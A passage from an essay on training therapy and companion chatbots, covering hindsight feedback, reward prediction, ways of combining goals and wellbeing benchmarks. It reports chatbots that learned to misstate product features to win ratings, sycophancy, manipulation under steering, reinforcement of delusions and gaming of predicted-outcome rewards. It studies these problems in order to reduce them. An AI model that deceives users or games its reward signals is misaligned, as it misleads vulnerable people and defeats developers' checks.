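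Other states are making similar choices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists New York's S-3008C and SB 243 among the first laws on companion chatbots. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots addresses the company's interests more directly by restricting advertising during conversations and the sale of users' health information. California may also revise its approach. A bill to amend the section on companies' duties had passed the state Senate and was before an Assembly committee by July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*.

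## Training with delayed judgements and several goals

Laws and medical ethics rule out some choices, but the developer of a general chatbot still decides most of what it learns. Suppose a developer wants the chatbot to serve Ruth's later judgement and her health as well as her wishes at eleven o'clock. The standard training method uses ratings that people give within minutes, so it provides data only on immediate wishes. The developer needs a way to train on later judgements and a rule for combining them with immediate ones.

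### Asking people later

To collect delayed judgements, a company could ask Ruth three weeks after a conversation whether she is glad the chatbot replied as it did, and give her a health anxiety questionnaire. In their *Position* paper, Anderson and colleagues recommend optional follow-ups like this, first for evaluating chatbots and later, once researchers have validated the measures, for training them. Questions about people's own goals may also capture some clinical benefit. *From Goals to Gains*, a study of psychotherapy patients, found that those who reached their personal goals also tended to have better results on standard measures, most consistently for symptoms, though the link varied with the type of goal.

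Surveys are cheap to send, but they produce little data, since one answer may have to cover twenty conversations. They also miss people who have left. Suppose 1,000 people like Ruth use a coaching chatbot, which helps 500 of them, and another 1,000 use a reassuring one, which helps 300. Most of the 500 people helped by coaching then stop using the chatbot, so only 15% of them answer the survey, compared with 40% of everyone else. For coaching, the company hears from 75 people who were helped and 200 who weren't, an apparent success rate of 27%. For reassurance, it hears from 120 and 280, or 30%, so it would train its chatbot to reassure. Paying a random sample to answer, including people who have left, would reduce the bias but make each answer much more expensive.

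Privacy is the other difficulty. To link Ruth's answer to a conversation, the company has to store what she wrote about her fears, along with a way to contact her. Anderson and colleagues want companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. This protects users, but people who agree to share health information may differ from those who refuse.

### Predictions and whole conversations

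A developer who can't wait three months for every answer could train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out. It would learn from earlier conversations whose outcomes are known, and could then score each new reply:

reward for a reply = predicted outcome after it − predicted outcome before it

Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance that Ruth will be less anxious in three months. The chatbot immediately receives a reward of −0.02 if a reassuring reply lowers the prediction to 38%, or +0.06 if a coaching reply raises it to 46%. Anderson and colleagues point to a technique called potential-based shaping, which adds rewards like these to the reward for the real outcome. The extra rewards come to the same total whatever the chatbot does, so they speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, but the developer still has to choose which outcome to aim for.

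Training on predictions alone removes this protection. The chatbot could then be rewarded for getting Ruth to write the kind of hopeful message that people who recover tend to write, even if she was not recovering. The predictor also needs many real outcomes to learn from, so it has the same dropout and privacy problems as the surveys.

Scoring single replies for signs of good practice is easier. Anderson and colleagues suggest checking whether a reply helps the user tolerate ambiguity, consider another person's perspective, or feel supported without necessarily feeling agreed with. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also calls for short-term measures that predict long-term flourishing, because long-term data are hard to collect. But someone still has to show that these signs predict better lives. A psychologist might judge that a reply helped Ruth tolerate ambiguity, even though it left her just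 as anxious.

Comparing whole conversations takes the most resources. The developer finds out which of two conversations left its user with less regret or a clearer view of the problem, and trains the chatbot to produce more like that one. The developer doesn't have to work out how much each reply contributed, but every comparison requires two later outcomes. The main source of bias is that users differ. If Ruth's conversations turn out better than Daniel's, she may have been less ill to begin with. Randomly assigning users to versions of the chatbot would help, but it would require many users. A person or model would also have to read far more private material than when judging a single reply.

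### Simulated hindsight

All these methods let real people experience bad advice before the developer learns that it was bad. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, have a language model simulate the consequences instead. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

Their reasoning starts from the fact that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out. The advice influences that guess, so a chatbot can earn high ratings by making people too optimistic. If U is how good an outcome is for the user, the difference is roughly:

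immediate rating = average U, according to the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight rating = average U, according to the simulator's predictions

The chatbot can change the user's beliefs, but it can't change the simulator's predictions if the simulator doesn't see what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator therefore gives the chatbot no incentive to deceive.

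The researchers tested this on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about three products. A large language model played the customer, bought a product or nothing, and judged the chatbot's service, either immediately or after learning how the purchase turned out. The researchers trained smaller models on these judgements and calculated each customer's "true utility", which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

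During training on immediate judgements, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two trained chatbots in invented shopping scenarios.

| Result for human participants | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on simulated hindsight |
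|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. Training on hindsight also helped outside shopping. The model invented fewer facts on general tests, but it was only slightly less sycophantic than the original.

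Therapy would be much harder to simulate. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, whatever the chatbot says, but Ruth's outcome consists partly of what she comes to believe and feel. The simulator would have to take the conversation into account because it helps cause the outcome, but what the chatbot said could then distort the simulator's predictions. The developer would also have to build in an answer to whether reassurance prolongs health anxiety. If the developer assumed that it does, the chatbot would learn to act on that assumption, and the results would appear to support it. The simulated Ruth might even approve because the chatbot had changed her standards.

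Simulation is quick, avoids dropout and needs no follow-up data from patients, so it could help with practical advice whose results are easy to predict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages need more sophisticated simulations.

### Three ways to combine goals

Suppose the developer has reliable scores for three replies to Ruth. The first reassures her. The second coaches her by answering once and then helping her get through the evening without asking again. The third only refers her to a therapist. The scores are invented, and 1 is the best possible.

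| Reply | Momentary rating | Hindsight approval | Symptom benefit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Coach | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Refer only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. The developer gives each goal a weight, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. With equal weights this is the average, so coaching wins. Now let the momentary rating have weight w, and split the rest equally between the other two goals:

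reassure = 0.9w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 + 0.65w

coach = 0.5w + 0.75(1 − w) = 0.75 − 0.25w

The totals are equal when 0.9w = 0.5, or w ≈ 0.56. Above that value, reassurance has the highest total. No choice of weights gives referral alone the highest total, because coaching scores higher on all three goals.

The effect of each weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. If the developer kept equal weights but scored momentary ratings out of 3 instead of 1, reassurance would total 2.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 3.2 and coaching 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 3.0. This seemingly technical choice of units would have led the chatbot to reassure Ruth rather than coach her.

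With a constraint, the developer sets a minimum for one goal and then maximises another. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* proposes such a training method, on the grounds that goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness have no natural common scale. If the developer requires a symptom benefit of at least 0.5, reassurance is ruled out, however pleasant, and coaching is again the best choice. If the minimum were above 0.7, no reply would qualify.

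Constraints can also select compromises that weighting the goals can't. Suppose one reply scores 1 for comfort and 0 for benefit, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 for both. Any weighted average gives the third reply 0.4 and at least one of the others 0.5 or more, so the third is never chosen. Requiring at least 0.3 for both goals leaves only the third.

But it matters whether the minimum applies to every user or to the average. A chatbot that reassured a third of its users and coached the rest would have an average symptom benefit of 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.5, which meets the requirement even though a third of users get almost no benefit. Developers should check for this because, in Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot learned to treat a vulnerable 2% of users differently.

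A strict ranking compares replies on the most important goal and uses the next one only to break a tie. Coaching wins if symptom benefit or hindsight approval comes first, and reassurance wins if the momentary rating does. A strict ranking makes sense when somebody's life is in immediate danger, because no amount of comfort should outweigh the danger, but it is too rigid for most conversations. If symptom benefit came first, a harsh reply that scored 0.71 for symptom benefit, 0.2 for hindsight approval and 0.1 for momentary rating would beat coaching by 0.01, although Ruth would dislike it now and later. A less strict version treats every reply above some threshold as good enough on the top goal and chooses among them by the next goal.

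The developer cannot work out from the scores in the table which rule, weights or minimum to use. A developer who raises w from 0.5 to 0.6 has decided that Ruth's comfort tonight justifies a worse result later, even if the change looked like adjusting a setting. Choosing weights is therefore an ethical decision, and whoever makes it should be able to explain it to the people it affects.

Companies already make decisions like this. Anthropic tested whether its Claude 4.5 models could change direction partway through conversations in which an older model might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had emphasised pushing back when training Haiku, which users sometimes find excessive, and it reduced this tendency in Opus.

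### A therapy chatbot with six goals

Beikzadeh, Asadollah Salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, tried combining several goals for a therapy chatbot. They surveyed 335 people who had had a mental health disorder in the previous two years, 62.7% of whom gave empathy the highest priority. The researchers chose five goals that patients value (empathy, active listening, trust, autonomy and support for self-motivated change) and added safety.

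The researchers turned 150 of the survey responses into patient profiles. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 requests for help from Reddit, and GPT-5 ranked the replies while playing patients with these profiles. The researchers then used a multi-objective form of direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies. Training pushes the chatbot more strongly towards the more empathetic reply in a pair if that reply is also safer, but the push is weaker or reversed if it is less safe. This approximates optimising a weighted sum of the goals.

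The first experiment compared seven models on 600 new requests, again with GPT-5 playing the patients. The table gives results for three of the models.

| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety, with equal weights | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Separate empathy and safety models, merged afterwards | 52.5% | 58.4% |

These percentages show how often a model's reply beat a rival's, so they don't mean that 62.6% of replies were safe. Adding safety as a goal made the chatbot beat its rivals on safety more often, but reduced its lead on empathy.

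In the second experiment, the model trained on all six goals won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, while the original model won 1.1%. Its safety score was 52.3%, not significantly above the original's 46.8%. Beikzadeh and colleagues suggest that the extra goals weakened the training's emphasis on safety. They also write that safety must be a hard constraint, and that including it in the training objective stops a model from trading it for patients' approval. A weighted sum doesn't rule out that trade, because a large enough gain in empathy can make up for a loss of safety; only a required minimum level of safety would.

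GPT-5 supplied the training preferences and also judged the results, so the chatbot may have learned what GPT-5 favours. As a check, six licensed clinicians compared the six-goal model with the original on 100 requests without knowing which was which. They preferred the six-goal model on every criterion, but their agreement was only 0.18 for safety and 0.05 for overall preference, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also didn't judge the empathy-only model, so their ratings can't confirm the trade-off in the table.

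The study measured no patient outcomes, and no patient used the chatbot for treatment. All six goals, including safety, relied on judgements of single replies, so the study shows how to balance immediate judgements against each other, but not against later benefit. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues move closer to clinical practice with TherapyGym, which evaluates and improves chatbots on their safety and on how faithfully they follow cognitive behavioural therapy over several turns. Following the method of a proven treatment is a better sign that a chatbot will help than sounding empathetic, but it doesn't show that patients recover.

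### A mode that users choose

If no set of weights suits everyone, users could choose their own. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues work on models that let the weights on different goals vary during use. But few people would know how to set a weight for hindsight approval. Anderson and colleagues' optional wellbeing mode would offer a simpler choice between three roles for the chatbot.

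As a concierge, the chatbot does what the user asks, so it would answer Ruth's question. As a collaborator, it thinks the problem through with her and might ask what another answer would settle. As a coach, it challenges her when that matters and might point out that this is the tenth night in a row. It would give a brief reason based on her goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it or switch roles. It would also look for patterns across conversations, including repeated requests for reassurance. Providers would publish what each mode optimises and repeat their wellbeing tests after major updates.

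One of four objections that Anderson and colleagues answer is that such a chatbot would seem intrusive or moralising. They reply that the new mode is optional, so ordinary preference training can stay the default. This avoids imposing the mode on everyone, but it also limits the benefit, because the people who would gain most from being challenged may never choose it. Kumar and colleagues asked 148 students to rank three chatbots for personal advice: an ordinary one, a coach or counsellor, and a friend. The coach was a minority choice at every level of trust in AI, and students who trusted AI more leaned towards the friend.

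Another objection is that measuring long-term outcomes is impractical and threatens privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept the difficulty, but point out that companies already optimise for signals such as retention, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a good argument for measuring outcomes, but the measurements may still be too inaccurate to train on. Their plan to start with evaluation is sensible, because a biased survey does less damage when it is used to evaluate a system than when it is used to train one.

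The charge of paternalism is easier to answer, because Ruth has chosen the coach, knows why it is challenging her and can overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can still influence her, and want those audited too. However, she will most want to overrule the coach at eleven o'clock. Delaying cancellation, as suggested for her Sunday rule, would help, but some users would see the delay as a restriction.

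Finally, critics may argue that companies can solve the problem with instructions and interface features, without retraining the model. Anderson and colleagues reply that such features will keep conflicting with a model that has learned to seek approval. Some evidence supports their view. Transluce, an independent evaluator, found that apart from banners showing crisis resources, consumer chatbot apps weren't generally safer than the same models accessed through developers' tools, though those apps weren't testing a coaching mode. Rumage (2025), in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*, reports that most chatbots behaved safely by default on a test called HumaneBench, but were easy to steer into manipulative or harmful replies. Instructions can evidently change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal, so they are useful to a careful company, but relying on them alone is risky.

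Choosing a role leaves several problems unsolved. Ruth may choose the coach by day and the concierge at night, and giving her a menu doesn't determine which choice should count. The right role can also change during a conversation, such as when an enthusiastic user mentions that they have stopped sleeping. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are poorly equipped to notice this and change role. Someone also still has to decide what the coach is for. A coach that learned to maximise questionnaire scores would treat Ruth differently from one that learned to maximise her later approval, even if both were called coaches.

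### Benchmarks for wellbeing

Developers need a way to check whether a new version of a chatbot is better or worse for its users. The broadest current test is Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues' *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which combines 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a teenager or adult in conversations of up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judges whether the tested model showed a particular helpful behaviour or avoided a harmful one.

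Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the helpful behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful one 53.1% of the time. The table gives results for seven of them. The last column gives equal weight to each benchmark rather than to each conversation.

| Model | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Harmful behaviour avoided, benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
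| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 25.8% |

Changing the weights moves Luna from second to fourth at avoiding harm and Claude Sonnet 5 from fourth to second, so a company could truthfully advertise either ranking.

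The results also varied by topic. On measures from HumaneBench, models showed 64.4% of the helpful behaviours and avoided 34.0% of the harmful ones. The figures were 67.1% and 60.0% for VERA-MH, which concerns suicide risk, and 80.1% and 53.9% for the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Models were good at suggesting healthy ways to cope, but they avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7% of the conversations that tested this. A reply could therefore help Ruth with her anxiety and still encourage her to come back.

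The simulated users pressed the chatbots to fail, so these figures don't estimate how chatbots behave in ordinary use. Luna was also both a judge and one of the models tested, and it may have scored itself or its sibling Terra too high. In a check on four measures, Luna agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of cases, but pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the measure. This suggests that experts disagree about some of the standards.

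Benchmarks also differ in what they reward. In one ImpactBench conversation, a user pressed Terra for a definite answer about a job offer, and Terra told them to turn it down. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe this as a failure because the model took over the user's decision. But the scoring guide in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) gives credit for strongly persuading users to act in line with an aspect of flourishing. That item has a weight of 1, compared with 0.25 for conciseness and 5 for agreement with at least 75% of the relevant principles. Someone who values autonomy above all might give persuasion a negative weight.

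Tests of how models respond to crises show clearer progress. In August 2026, Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models, which it scored on 14 behaviours. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated a troubling request, such as one for help writing farewell notes, as a practical task.

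Less obvious problems are harder to catch. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than signs of an eating disorder, which users presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced a benchmark, developed with the help of more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress, relationships and caring for others as well as emergencies. Ruth's repeated question is also a less obvious problem, since no single night would look alarming to a judge.

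Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark measures chatbots' behaviour rather than its effects on people. A model can pass a test of supporting autonomy without making anyone more autonomous. Researchers could check whether the scores predict benefits to patients by randomly assigning similar patients to chatbots with high or low scores, following their symptoms, and asking months later whether they were glad of the help. If the scores didn't predict either result, a developer who trained on them would be replacing one unreliable proxy with another.
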